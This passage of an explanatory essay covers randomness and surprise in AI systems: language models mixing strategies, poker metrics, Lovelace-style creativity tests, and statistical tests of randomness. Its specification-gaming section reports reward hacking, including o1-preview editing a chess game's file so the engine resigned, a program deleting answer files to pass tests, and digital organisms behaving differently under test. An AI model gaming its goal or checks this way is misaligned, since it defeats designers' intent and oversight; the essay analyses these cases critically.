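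Letting the models see their earlier choices made their totals more even but did not make their choices unpredictable. When told to choose two letters equally often over ten decisions, five of the six models came within about five percentage points of an even split, but they switched letters between 80% and 99% of the time, so anyone who had seen the last choice could usually predict the next. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, which ten fair coin tosses produce only about a quarter of the time.

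### What a random number generator repairs

Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, and let them decide whether and how to use it. When the prompt stated the probabilities, all six models used the tool almost every time, and they usually chose the named letter if the number was below that letter's probability. Their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less, roughly what chance alone would produce.

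In the game, the models had to choose the mix themselves, and the tool helped some of them much more than others. To measure exploitability, Foster used half of a model's replies to each prompt to find the opponent's best action, and the other half to measure what that action would earn. This avoids counting chance patterns in the replies as exploitable. The last two columns show the opponent's gain as a percentage of equilibrium earnings, averaged over both roles and all the prizes.

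| Model | Used the tool at k = 2 | Used the tool at k = 4 and 8 | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 99% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99% | 85% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 96% | 62% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 62% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 98% | 7% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97% | 94% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

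With the tool, the gains against Haiku and Luna were too small to distinguish from zero. Gemma used the tool when the actions offered equal prizes and mostly ignored it once Top offered a larger one, which is when Gemma most needed to resist choosing Top.

Nemotron used the tool in nearly every decision but chose the wrong probabilities. As Column at k = 8, it chose Left about 31% of the time instead of 12.5%. A Row player who always chose Top against it would earn about 3.1u, compared with 1.9u in equilibrium. Each of Nemotron's choices may have been properly random, but a better random number generator would not have corrected the probabilities.

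Foster concludes that a designer who knows the right probabilities should state them and supply the tool. The designer of the security agent knows them, and could also have ordinary code pick the server with those probabilities, so that the model only has to inspect it. If the model has to work out the probabilities itself, Foster recommends checking before deployment how often it makes each choice, though this only detects the problem and doesn't fix it.

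### Mixing in poker

In the pennies game, the correct mix is a single number for each player. A poker player needs a mix for every combination of cards and earlier bets. Singla, Garg and Singh (2026), in *Poker Arena*, had seven language models play 1,000 hands of no-limit Texas Hold'em against one another. They scored nine abilities, including "strategic mixing". For this score, they grouped decisions by betting round and the player's position at the table, and calculated for each group with at least ten decisions:

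mixing = 1 − (number of times the player took the most common action / number of decisions)

The score is the average over the groups. A player that always folds scores 0, and one that divides its decisions evenly among four actions scores 0.75. Singla and colleagues say that play close to equilibrium typically scores between 0.35 and 0.55, and that a score below 0.30 suggests almost deterministic play.

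The measure leaves out the player's cards, so a fixed rule can score the same as a mixed strategy. Suppose a player always raises with the best 40% of her hands and folds the rest. She scores 0.4, inside the reference range, although her cards determine everything she does. Opponents cannot predict whether she will raise, because they cannot see her cards. But once she raises, they know her hand is strong and can fold all but their best hands.

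She needs to bluff, and game theory gives the rate. Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot on the last betting round, and she bets another 100 either with a winning hand or as a bluff. Her opponent must pay 100 to call, and he gains 200 if she is bluffing. If a fraction b of her bets are bluffs, calling is worth

200b − 100(1 − b)

to him on average. This is zero when b is 1/3. If she bluffs less often than that, he should fold, and if she bluffs more often, he should call. The mixing score cannot show whether she has the right rate, because it counts a bet with a winning hand and a bluff as the same action.

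Winnings do not measure exploitability either. Claude Opus 4.6 won by far the most chips in the tournament but came only fifth on the average of the nine scores. Its winnings measure how well it did against these six opponents over 1,000 hands, not how much a player who had studied its weaknesses could win. A thousand hands are also too few to separate the models in the middle of the ranking. At a table of seven, even an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a result, because two opponents can change their play in ways that hurt a third player.

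Researchers have calculated exploitability directly for smaller versions of poker. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues published a strategy for two-player Hold'em with fixed bet sizes, against which even a perfect opponent could gain less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. This calculation requires the player's probability of choosing each action in every possible situation, which a tester could not collect from a language model by asking it one question at a time.

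### Opponents who play badly

Poker players often object that equilibrium play is too cautious, and Singla and colleagues acknowledge that it wins less than it could against weak opponents. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The equilibrium player, who chooses all three equally often, breaks even on average. A player who always chooses paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter.

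The objection also applies to the security agent. If an intruder attacks server 2 every night, an agent that chooses evenly catches him only a quarter of the time. An agent that noticed the pattern and always inspected server 2 would catch him every time. A manager would probably think the first agent was the faulty one.

But the second agent is safe only while the intruder keeps his habit. He may have started it deliberately, to draw the agent to server 2 before attacking server 3. An agent that follows him completely has the maximum exploitability of 25 percentage points. The even choice can't be exploited this way and requires no assumptions about who the intruder is, so it is a better standard when the designer knows little about him.

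A designer can also compromise. If the agent inspects server 2 on 40% of nights and each of the others on 20%, it catches the habitual intruder 40% of the time instead of 25%. If the intruder adapts and switches to another server, his success rate rises only from 75% to 80%. The designer could let the agent adapt as long as its exploitability never exceeds five percentage points, and a tester could check that limit regardless of how the agent models its opponent.

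Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm, whose 2015 work Singla and colleagues cite, studied how to exploit an opponent while limiting the possible loss. Roughly, a player can safely risk what the opponent has already given away through mistakes. For example, a poker opponent gives away winnings by making hopeless calls. The habitual intruder gives nothing away, because attacking server 2 every night succeeds as often as any other plan against an agent that chooses evenly. The agent therefore has no winnings to risk, and if it shifts even slightly towards server 2, it is betting that the intruder will not notice.

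## Systems meant to surprise their own designers

The designer of the security agent can calculate the right inspection probabilities before the agent starts work, but the designers of the research system, who want a proof or a molecule that nobody has found, have no similar calculation to make. They want the system to surprise them, but most surprising outputs, such as a proof with a mistake in it, are useless. They have to write a specification that distinguishes useful surprises from useless ones without listing either.

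### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. On a strict reading, a machine that surprises the person who instructed it has either broken down or received the wrong instructions.

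Turing (1950) replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that machines surprised him all the time. He admitted that this was often his own fault, because he would hastily assume that two voltages were equal, forget the assumption, and then be surprised by the result of the experiment. But he thought the objection that machines cannot surprise us rests on the fallacy that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. A programmer can understand every line of a program that looks for the factors of 8,633 and still not know that it will print 89 and 97.

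Turing also separated two kinds of mistake. An "error of functioning" is a mechanical or electrical fault. An "error of conclusion" can occur in a machine that works perfectly, when somebody gives its output a meaning and the output is false, as when it types "0 = 1". A surprising output may come from either kind of mistake or from none, and being surprised is not enough to tell which. The programmer can find out by multiplying 89 by 97, which lets her recognise a correct output that she could not have listed beforehand.

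### When nobody can explain the output

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, turned Lovelace's objection into a test. They were dissatisfied with Turing's own test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, because they thought it encouraged programmers to build tricks. A system passes the Lovelace Test if

- it produces some output,
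- it does so by a process it can repeat, so that a hardware fluke does not count, and
- its designer, or someone with the same knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it did so.

Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the criticism that no machine can pass the original Lovelace Test, because anyone with the means to build a system could, given enough time, explain what it did. If the system learns, they could work out which data led to the output. Whether this criticism is right depends on what counts as an explanation. The designer of a large neural network can replay every multiplication behind an answer, so in one sense she can explain every answer it gives. But if an explanation has to be a reason that a person can follow, she can explain very few, and the network might pass the test with something as trivial as a misspelled word.

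An unexplained output is also not necessarily a good one. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) describes a circuit from an experiment by Adrian Thompson. He used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes many slightly altered copies of its candidate solutions, keeps those that score best and repeats. After 5,000 generations, it had arranged the elements of a reconfigurable chip into a circuit that perfectly distinguished a high-frequency signal from a lower one. When Thompson disabled elements that were not connected to the main circuit, the circuit performed worse, apparently because those elements had been affecting it electromagnetically. No engineer would have designed it that way. But it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on quirks of that particular chip, so anyone who wanted a product would have had to reject it.

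A designer may also fail to explain an output out of ignorance. In an interview with Mind Matters (2020), Bringsjord said that the right sort of novel would get his attention, but he would have to make sure nobody had stored it in the machine beforehand. He would also have to rule out passages stored by someone who expected him not to recognise Proust.

Riedl's replacement, the Lovelace 2.0 Test, drops the requirement that nobody can explain the output. A human evaluator chooses a type of work and any number of constraints that can be put into words. In Riedl's example, the evaluator asks for a love story in which aliens abduct the boy and the girl has to save the world with the help of a talking cat. The evaluator then judges whether the result is a story that meets the constraints. Evaluators add constraints until the system fails, and its score is the average number of constraints at which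 it fails. No story generator could write the story in Riedl's example in 2014, but today's chatbots can do it in seconds.

This solves the problem of listing correct outputs, since the evaluator describes what an acceptable story must contain and leaves the rest open. But it would not suit the research system, because Riedl asks only for work as good as an average unskilled person's. A referee vetoes tasks that would be unrealistic for such a person, and that would rule out an open conjecture. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence (2025)*, which applies these tests to AI-generated art, counts meeting the constraints as well as an average person does as compelling evidence of intelligence. Even if that is right, the research system's makers want results that no person has achieved.

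### Unpredictable moves and predictable wins

Someone watching a strong chess program play an amateur cannot predict the program's next move but can be almost certain that it will win. If a program that picks legal moves at random took its place, the moves would be at least as hard to predict, but the spectator would expect it to lose.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes a 2008 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, which describes this as "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". A thought experiment in the post, with Garry Kasparov as the strong player, shows why a measure of unpredictability can't distinguish strong play from random play. Suppose a spectator gives a strong chess program's three candidate moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and his estimates are well calibrated, so that moves he rates at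 30% are played 30% of the time. A second program draws its moves at random with the same probabilities. Move by move, the spectator finds the two programs equally hard to predict. But the strong program plays his third choice only when that move is good, while the random one also plays it when it loses the queen.

Turing had already written a program that was unpredictable in much the same way as a random number generator, and nobody could have expected it to achieve anything. It used only 1,000 units of storage on the Manchester computer and, given any sixteen-figure number, returned another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried.

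A designer who wants discoveries should therefore specify the outcome and leave the actions open. As a program gets more capable, she becomes less sure of what it will do and more sure of the outcome it will reach. Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, calls this "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who complained that he could not write convincing characters more intelligent than himself. Specifying the outcome works in chess because the rules define a win, but a designer who has written down the wrong goal can be just as confident that a capable system will reach it.

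### Whether anyone can predict a smarter system

Yampolskiy claims to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict what a system more intelligent than humans will do to achieve its goals, even if they know what the goals are. His proof is short:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of such a system.
2. Then she can make the same decisions herself.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as intelligent as the system.
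4. But the system is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition was false.

The argument goes wrong when it infers that anyone who can predict a system must be as intelligent as it is. A woman who does not know how a knight moves could run a copy of a chess program, with the same seed, a few seconds ahead of the original and announce every move correctly. She would have predicted the program without being as good at chess herself. Counted together, she and her computer are as good as the program, but this is consistent with the definition, which compares the system with people, not with people who have a copy of it.

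Yampolskiy could reply that he means someone who predicts by thought alone. This makes his argument much stronger, since a person who could work out every decision in every situation would effectively have the system's abilities. But it shows only that someone without those abilities must get some decisions wrong. It does not show that any particular decision is beyond her. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three counters, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With ten left, the only winning move is to take two, because the opponent then faces eight and cannot avoid losing. A child who has learned to leave a multiple of four can predict that a superintelligent player will take two.

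He concedes that better-than-chance prediction remains possible and that prediction is hardest in unfamiliar domains. He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the predicted. This holds for an amateur watching a grandmaster, but a beginner's blunders can also surprise a grandmaster, and Turing's small program was hard to predict even though it had no intelligence.

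The copy is also less useful outside a board game. To predict an agent that sends emails and reads the replies, an engineer would have to know the replies in advance. So Yampolskiy's conclusion may hold in practice for many systems, though for a reason that isn't in his proof.

He concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This needs another premise, because an unforeseeable action is dangerous only if the designer has failed to exclude the harmful ones or the system can get round the limits. If the security agent has no permission to shut servers down, we can predict that it won't, even though nobody can predict which server it will inspect tonight. Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, made a similar point about much more powerful systems, saying that we can exclude some possibilities, for instance by the laws of physics. A system cleverer than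 its designer is quite likely to have harmful actions left open to it, and to get round its limits, but these claims need separate arguments.

### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define the kind of surprise that discovery brings in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They call a system "open-ended" for an observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer. They borrow a remark by the researcher Lisa Soros that such a system will surprise us "in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

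The system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as scientific papers, aircraft designs or strategies for a game. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer predicts a later one, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E is the average over any randomness in the artifacts.

Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

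Novelty means that, however much the observer has seen, the system will always later produce something harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the past always makes a given future artifact easier to predict.

Hughes and colleagues use a research laboratory as an informal example, and a simple version of it can carry numbers. Suppose that each paper from the laboratory introduces one new idea and uses all the earlier ones. A student at another university has read the first t papers, and her loss on paper T is the number of ideas in it that she has not met:

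ℓ(t, T) = T − t

A reader who has read one paper would find four unfamiliar ideas in paper 5 and nine in paper 10. The work is novel because that number rises in later papers. It is also learnable, because reading two more papers would reduce the unfamiliar ideas in paper 5 from four to two.

Random noise does not meet both conditions, novelty and learnability. A program that returns random digits is not novel, because later digits are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If the loss on each digit is −log₂ of the probability the observer gave to it, an observer who knows that all ten digits are equally likely expects a loss of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, on every digit. Hughes and colleagues make this argument with a television that shows only static. They add a second television, on which someone keeps switching to a channel with an arbitrary new pattern of noise. The second television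 can remain novel, but it is not learnable, because having seen the old channels doesn't help the viewer predict the next one.

The security agent fails for the same reason as the static, and it should. An intruder who knows that the agent chooses evenly will always face 2 bits of uncertainty each night. The designer wanted this, because the intruder should learn nothing from the agent.

Because the definition depends on the observer, a system can stop being open-ended when its audience changes. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended for human experts. Experts could study its play and improve against it, while its training kept producing new strategies that beat them. An average player would eventually stop learning from it, and an oracle that already knew perfect play would find nothing new. Another of their examples, an agent called AdA that learns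 tasks in a simulated 3D world, starts to run out of novelty after about a month of training.

The definition is partly too strict for the research system. A computer may be able to check a proof that no mathematician understands, and the system's makers would presumably accept that proof even though they learned nothing from it. Hughes and colleagues would object that people cannot oversee a system whose products they do not understand. The definition is also too lenient, because a system could meet it by finding ever cleverer ways to cheat, each easier to foresee for someone who had studied the earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues list this among the risks, and say it is an open problem how to direct a system towards an objective while keeping it open-ended.

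### Discoveries and loopholes

In "specification gaming", a system meets its stated goal in a way that its designers reject. Lehman and colleagues collected many cases from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms. In one case from 1994, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies that gained speed by falling over, and some also somersaulted, but they didn't evolve useful legs.

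Another algorithm, GenProg, repairs faulty programs and keeps the versions that pass the most tests. Researchers gave it a buggy sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so the program passed.

The same collection includes surprises that the researchers welcomed. Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage, so they had an algorithm search a simulator for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed it would find no way to walk without the feet touching the ground, but it found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. In another experiment, digital organisms had to follow a trail of food. They could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers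 expected even the best of them to take one step too many, but one organism evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end.

The falling creatures and the elbow-walking robot both did what the measure rewarded, in a way nobody had thought of. They differ in whether the behaviour served the measure's purpose, which neither the score nor the size of the surprise shows. Sims wanted a way of getting about, and a creature that has fallen over is no longer moving. Cully's team wanted gaits for a robot that might have lost the use of its feet, and such a robot could still walk on its elbows.

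The same behaviour can therefore be a loophole for one designer and a discovery for another. Ecarlat and colleagues disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it could not open or close, expecting the arm only to push a small box about. The algorithm found a way to hit the box so that it forced the fingers apart and lodged between them. This defeated the purpose of the experiment, but it would have been useful to a factory that had to load boxes with a broken gripper.

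Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, doubts that designers' intentions can separate correct behaviour from malfunction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where an AI satisfies its goal in a way that violates what its programmers intended, such as making people smile by paralysing their faces. Wolf-Brenner replies that people use AI largely because it finds solutions they have not thought of, and that nobody can intend a particular solution while still searching for it. His example is Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which the program estimated a human would play with a probability of one in 10,000. Its programmers intended it to win at Go but had hardly intended that move, so treating every unintended method as perverse would mean classifying the best move of the match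 as a malfunction.

Designers also cannot avoid the problem by approving each method in advance. Wolf-Brenner imagines a simulated mouse that has three possible actions in a maze and can chain up to ten of them. That allows 88,572 sequences, and most real systems have far more options.

He suggests that the literature may be confusing "unintended" with "unanticipated", and this distinction seems the right one to examine. Another of his examples helps explain it, though he uses it for a different purpose. He is a vegetarian who asks someone for a sandwich and gets ham and cheese. He thinks we should not blame the cook, who knew only half of what was expected. That is fair, but the sandwich is still wrong because it conflicts with something he already wanted when he ordered. Nobody at DeepMind already wanted AlphaGo to avoid Move 37. Designers can welcome a method they did not intend, as long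 as it does not conflict with an aim they already had.

In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) told several language models to win against a powerful chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. In some games, OpenAI's o1-preview edited the file that stored the position so that the engine was hopelessly behind and resigned. The model had written in its reasoning that the task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly.

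One rule says that a capable system's actions are unpredictable but its victory is predictable. Anyone who relied on it would have been right about that game, but would have overlooked the assumption that a win comes from playing chess. AlphaGo could win only by playing Go, because the software around the game limited it to legal moves, including strange ones like Move 37. The language models could also access the files, and nobody had told them not to tamper with those.

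### Limits, approval and what designers would have accepted

Designers can try to prevent loopholes by stating limits beforehand. A hard limit is clear, a program can often enforce it, and nobody can move it afterwards to suit the result. A rule against editing the game's files would have stopped o1-preview. But people have to think of the rule first. Gagné and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to design a system of lenses, and its solution beat two published families of designs by a factor of two. The solution met every formal requirement, but one of the lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Lehman and colleagues remark that experts fail to rule out such solutions because they seem too ridiculous to need excluding.

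Adding a missing rule may only reveal that another is missing. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find arrangements of carbon atoms with very low energy. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model to forbid this, but the algorithm then found another excellent result that broke a different law of physics, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Rules can also exclude too much. A rule that the robot must stay upright would have seemed harmless, but it would have prevented Cully's team from seeing the robot walk on its elbows.

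The alternative is to let designers look at each result and approve or reject it. Any optician would notice a lens tens of metres thick. But designers can only review a result after the system has produced it, and some loopholes do damage before then. One program that evolved under GenProg deleted the files containing the correct answers, which caused the test to give it and all its competitors perfect marks.

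Results that look too good to be true also have to be checked, because looking at them doesn't show which ones are correct. In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design a brake for aircraft landing on a carrier, and it produced almost perfect solutions suspiciously quickly. The solutions applied forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and came out as zero, which the simulator scored as a very gentle landing. Babak Hodjat's team was also suspicious of a program that seemed to have too few rules to do its job. They tested it on every possible case, and it was right every time, because it made clever use of the order in which the computer applied the rules.

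Checks can fail as well, especially if the system behaves differently from one run to the next. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster reproduction, so he tested each mutant in isolation and removed any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's fixed inputs and stop reproducing when they received them. When he randomised the inputs, some organisms only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their reproduction. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could reproduce faster afterwards. He solved the problem only by tracking reproduction rates along each line of descent.

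Approval is also subject to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. Lehman and colleagues warn readers about this bias because it makes the researchers' surprise seem foolish. It could also lead a designer to believe she had always wanted whatever got the best score.

A third criterion avoids that problem by asking whether the designers would have accepted the solution if someone had described it to them before the run. They need not have thought of it themselves. Sims would surely have rejected creatures that fall over, and an engineer would have rejected the lens. Cully's team would have accepted walking on elbows. This criterion explains why the vegetarian is entitled to send the sandwich back, and it fits our judgments about these cases better than stated limits do.

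Whether the designers would have approved a behaviour in advance is harder to judge, because nobody asked them. They may disagree with one another, and their answer depends on how the behaviour is described. Before the match, most professional Go players would have called AlphaGo's Move 37 a mistake if they had seen it on a diagram, but they would have accepted it if told that it would help win the game. If the description includes every consequence, though, the question comes close to asking for approval afterwards, and there is the same risk that a good score will sway the answer.

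A designer can get part of the benefit by writing down, before the system runs, what the result is for and any limits she can think of. Someone who has not seen the scores can then read a description of the method and judge whether it serves that purpose. For the sorting program, the description would be "returns an empty list", and a reviewer could reject it without seeing the test results. For Move 37, the reviewer would also need to know that the move was legal and helped to win. If the designer withheld that information, she would lose the kind of result she had built the system to find.

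## Testing whether a system is as unpredictable as intended

The research system's makers can check each proof on its own, but testing whether the security agent gives each server a one-in-four chance requires either logs from many nights or access to the mechanism that makes the choice. Testing tends to start with the logs because they are usually easier to get.

### How many runs a test needs

In a goodness-of-fit test, the tester works out how often a correct system would produce results at least as far from the expected ones as those she has seen. This probability is the p-value. If a coin lands heads 17 times in 20 flips, for example, she can count the equally likely sequences of 20 flips, of which there are 1,048,576. In 1,351 of them there are 17 or more heads, and in another 1,351 there are 17 or more tails, which would have been just as suspicious:

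p = 2,702 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.003

Testers often reject a system when p is below 0.05, so this coin fails. The p-value is not the probability that the coin is fair, so if the coin came straight from a bank, a tester might still attribute the result to luck.

Small biases take far more flips to detect. Suppose the coin lands heads 51% of the time and the tester wants an 80% chance of noticing. In n flips, the share of heads typically varies by about 0.5/√n, its standard deviation. With a threshold of 0.05, she rejects the coin if the share is more than 1.96 standard deviations from one half. To cross that line 80% of the time, the coin's true share has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond it:

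0.01 = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√n, so n ≈ 19,600

With half the bias, she would need four times as many flips.

For more than two outcomes, the usual measure is the chi-squared statistic, which adds up the squared differences between the observed and expected counts:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Suppose the security agent inspects the four servers 34, 26, 22 and 18 times in 100 nights. The expected count is 25 each, so χ² is 5.6. An agent that chose evenly would score at least this high about 13% of the time, so the security agent passes. But if it really does favour the servers in these proportions, an intruder who always attacks the fourth server succeeds 82% of the time, compared with 75% against an agent that chooses evenly. The same proportions over 400 nights would give a χ² of 22.4, which an agent that chose evenly would reach less than once in 10,000 tests.

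Passing therefore means only that the tester has not found a fault. She learns more by calculating which probabilities fit the data. After 18 inspections of the fourth server in 100 nights, a 95% confidence interval for its inspection probability is about 11% to 27%. That includes the intended 25%, but also 12%, at which the intruder would succeed 88% of the time.

With many possible outputs, the tester needs a different approach, because most outputs will never appear in her sample. Computer scientists describe her task as telling a uniform distribution over k values from any distribution at a total variation distance of at least ε. (This distance is half the sum of the differences between the two distributions' probabilities.) According to *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023), Oded Goldreich and Dana Ron proposed a simple test that counts collisions, meaning pairs of samples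 with the same value. Liam Paninski later proved that the task requires a number of samples of order

√k / ε²

and *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (2016) showed that counting collisions achieves this. Two samples from a uniform distribution match with probability 1/k. If the distribution is at least ε away from uniform, they match with probability at least (1 + 4ε²)/k. Because n samples contain n(n − 1)/2 pairs, collisions start to appear after about √k samples, for the same reason that a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include a shared birthday.

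The security agent has 16,384 possible weekly schedules, the square root of which is 128, so a tester would need on the order of 12,800 weeks of logs, or nearly 250 years, to detect a distance of 0.1. For the school lottery, which has about 6 × 10<sup>139</sup> possible lists of winners, no tester could collect enough draws. Testers therefore check particular features, such as how often each server appears in the schedules, and miss any fault that those features don't reflect.

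The formula also assumes that the tester knows which values the system should produce. *Generalized Uniformity Testing* (2017) proves that testing whether a distribution is uniform over some unknown set takes more samples, on the order of k<sup>2/3</sup>. A program that never picks option 7 and picks the other nine equally often would still pass that test. If the specification requires unequal probabilities, as it does when one server is worth more than the others, the number of samples needed rises only by a constant factor.

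A tester who runs many tests will get false alarms. With a threshold of 0.05, a good agent fails one test in twenty on average. If she runs 20 independent tests, it fails at least one with probability 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. If she tests it every week for a year, that rises to 93%. A common remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests this gives 0.0025, and the coin with 17 heads would narrowly pass, because its exact p-value is 0.0026. With a stricter threshold, the tests also miss more faults. Rerunning a failed test until it passes can hide faults too. A faulty agent that fails four times in five has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

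### Perfect counts and a predictable agent

An agent that inspects servers A, B, C and D in a repeating order has perfectly even counts. After 100 nights its χ² is zero, the best possible score, but an intruder who knows the pattern and has seen one night's choice can predict every later one. An agent that chose at random would inspect each server exactly 25 times in only about one in a thousand such periods. Perfectly even counts should therefore make a tester suspicious, but the usual test rejects only high scores.

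The sample sizes above all assume independent draws, so the tester has to check independence separately. She could count pairs of consecutive choices. There are 16 possible pairs, and the cycling agent produces only AB, BC, CD and DA. But an agent could also repeat this sixteen-night schedule forever:

A A B A C A D B B C B D C C D D

Every server appears four times, and every pair of consecutive choices appears exactly once, counting the pair formed when the schedule restarts. The agent therefore passes the tests for single choices and for pairs, but an intruder who recognises the schedule can predict every choice. Counting sequences of three nights would reveal the pattern, since only 16 of the 64 possible sequences occur. But for any length m, some cycle of 4<sup>m</sup> nights contains every sequence of m choices exactly once, so a predictable agent can pass a test of longer sequences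 by using a longer cycle.

A more direct test is to try to predict the agent. The tester gives the first part of the log to several prediction programs and counts how often each one predicts the rest correctly. If the agent chooses evenly and independently, every program has a 25% chance of being right each night, so a program that is right on 30% of 1,000 nights is strong evidence of a fault. This test is a practical version of the next-bit test and is close to what the intruder does. Even if all the programs fail, the tester does not know whether a better one would have succeeded.

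### What no output can show

A good pseudorandom generator passes every efficient test, and no log can show that somebody has a copy of its seed and can predict every choice. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) mentions an employee of the Multi-State Lottery Association in the United States who was convicted of installing software on the machine that controlled the Hot Lotto draw. He had used what he learned from it to buy winning tickets. Investigators later found that his code made the numbers predictable on only a few dates each year, so a statistician who tested all the draws would probably have found nothing wrong.

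The weakness can also be part of a published design. The US standards agency, NIST, approved a generator called Dual EC in the 2000s. Cryptographers soon realised that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret number for working out the generator's internal state from a short piece of output. Kroll and colleagues report that the National Security Agency very likely used this. Other people could not find the secret number by testing the output, however long they tested it.

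An official can also cheat with a sound generator. Suppose the head of the school wants his niece to get a place. She has a one in ten chance in each draw, but if he runs the program in private up to 22 times and publishes the first list with her name on it, her chance rises to about 90%. The published list still came from a random draw. As Kroll and colleagues point out, any outcome that the random choice could have produced has to count as valid, so nobody can prove from the list alone that anything improper happened.

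One measure of randomness that does not depend on an observer is the length of the shortest program that prints the log, but no program can calculate this length for every string. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a search that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose shortest program is longer than a million bits. The search would itself be a program that prints that string, and it would need far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. A tester who finds a short program that prints the log has proved that the log is not random in this sense, but she cannot in general prove that no such program exists.

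### Checking where the randomness comes from

An assessor can examine the physical process that supplies the seed, such as electronic noise, instead of judging the output. Engineers call this process the entropy source. The main American standard for assessing one is NIST SP 800-90B, *Recommendation for the entropy sources used for random bit generation* (Turan, Barker and colleagues, 2018).

The maker of a source has to explain why the source is unpredictable and estimate how much min-entropy each sample contains. A laboratory then collects a million consecutive samples. Unless there is good evidence that the samples are independent and all have the same distribution, the laboratory applies ten estimation methods and uses the lowest result. Several of these methods work by predicting the next sample from the earlier ones. The laboratory also restarts the source 1,000 times and compares the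 samples that follow each restart, because a source could produce varied numbers but begin with the same ones each time it starts.

The source must also monitor itself while running. One check raises an alarm when the same value appears too many times in a row. For a source with H bits of min-entropy per sample, the usual limit is

1 + 20/H, rounded up

For the security agent, with 2 bits a night, this gives 11, so its manager would have to see server 3 inspected on eleven consecutive nights before this check reported a fault. After any given night, an agent that is working correctly has about a one-in-a-million chance of inspecting the same server on each of the next ten nights.

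Statistical estimates alone would not be enough. If a dishonest maker built a device that encrypted the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a key he had kept, the output would appear full of entropy under all ten methods. The assessor therefore needs to know how the device works. A good entropy source is also no help if the seed never reaches the generator, as happened with Debian's keys. NIST addresses this in SP 800-90A, which specifies the generators, and SP 800-90C, *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator Constructions*, which covers how to combine them with entropy sources.

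*SP 800-90B in Depth and Revision* (Turan, 2023) presented plans to revise SP 800-90B, but NIST's website still listed the 2018 edition in May 2026. A revision of the generator standard, SP 800-90A, was also under way in April, according to the programme for ICM Conference's *NIST Update on SP 800-90A (DRBGs)* (2026).

### Committing to a seed before the draw

Kroll and colleagues propose a way for outsiders to check a draw without trusting whoever runs it. The program takes all its random choices from one recorded seed, so anyone with the seed can repeat the draw. To stop the operator from choosing a seed that gives a preferred result, Kroll and colleagues use a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope.

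To commit to a secret number, the school combines it with a random "opening key", computes a short code from the two and publishes the code. Nobody can work out the number from the code. The school cannot find a different number and key that produce the same code, so it cannot change the number after publishing. It opens the commitment later by publishing the number and the key, and anyone can check that they match the code.

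Applied to the school lottery, the procedure could work like this:

1. Before applications open, the school publishes the program it will use, or a commitment to it.
2. The school picks a secret random number and publishes a commitment to it.
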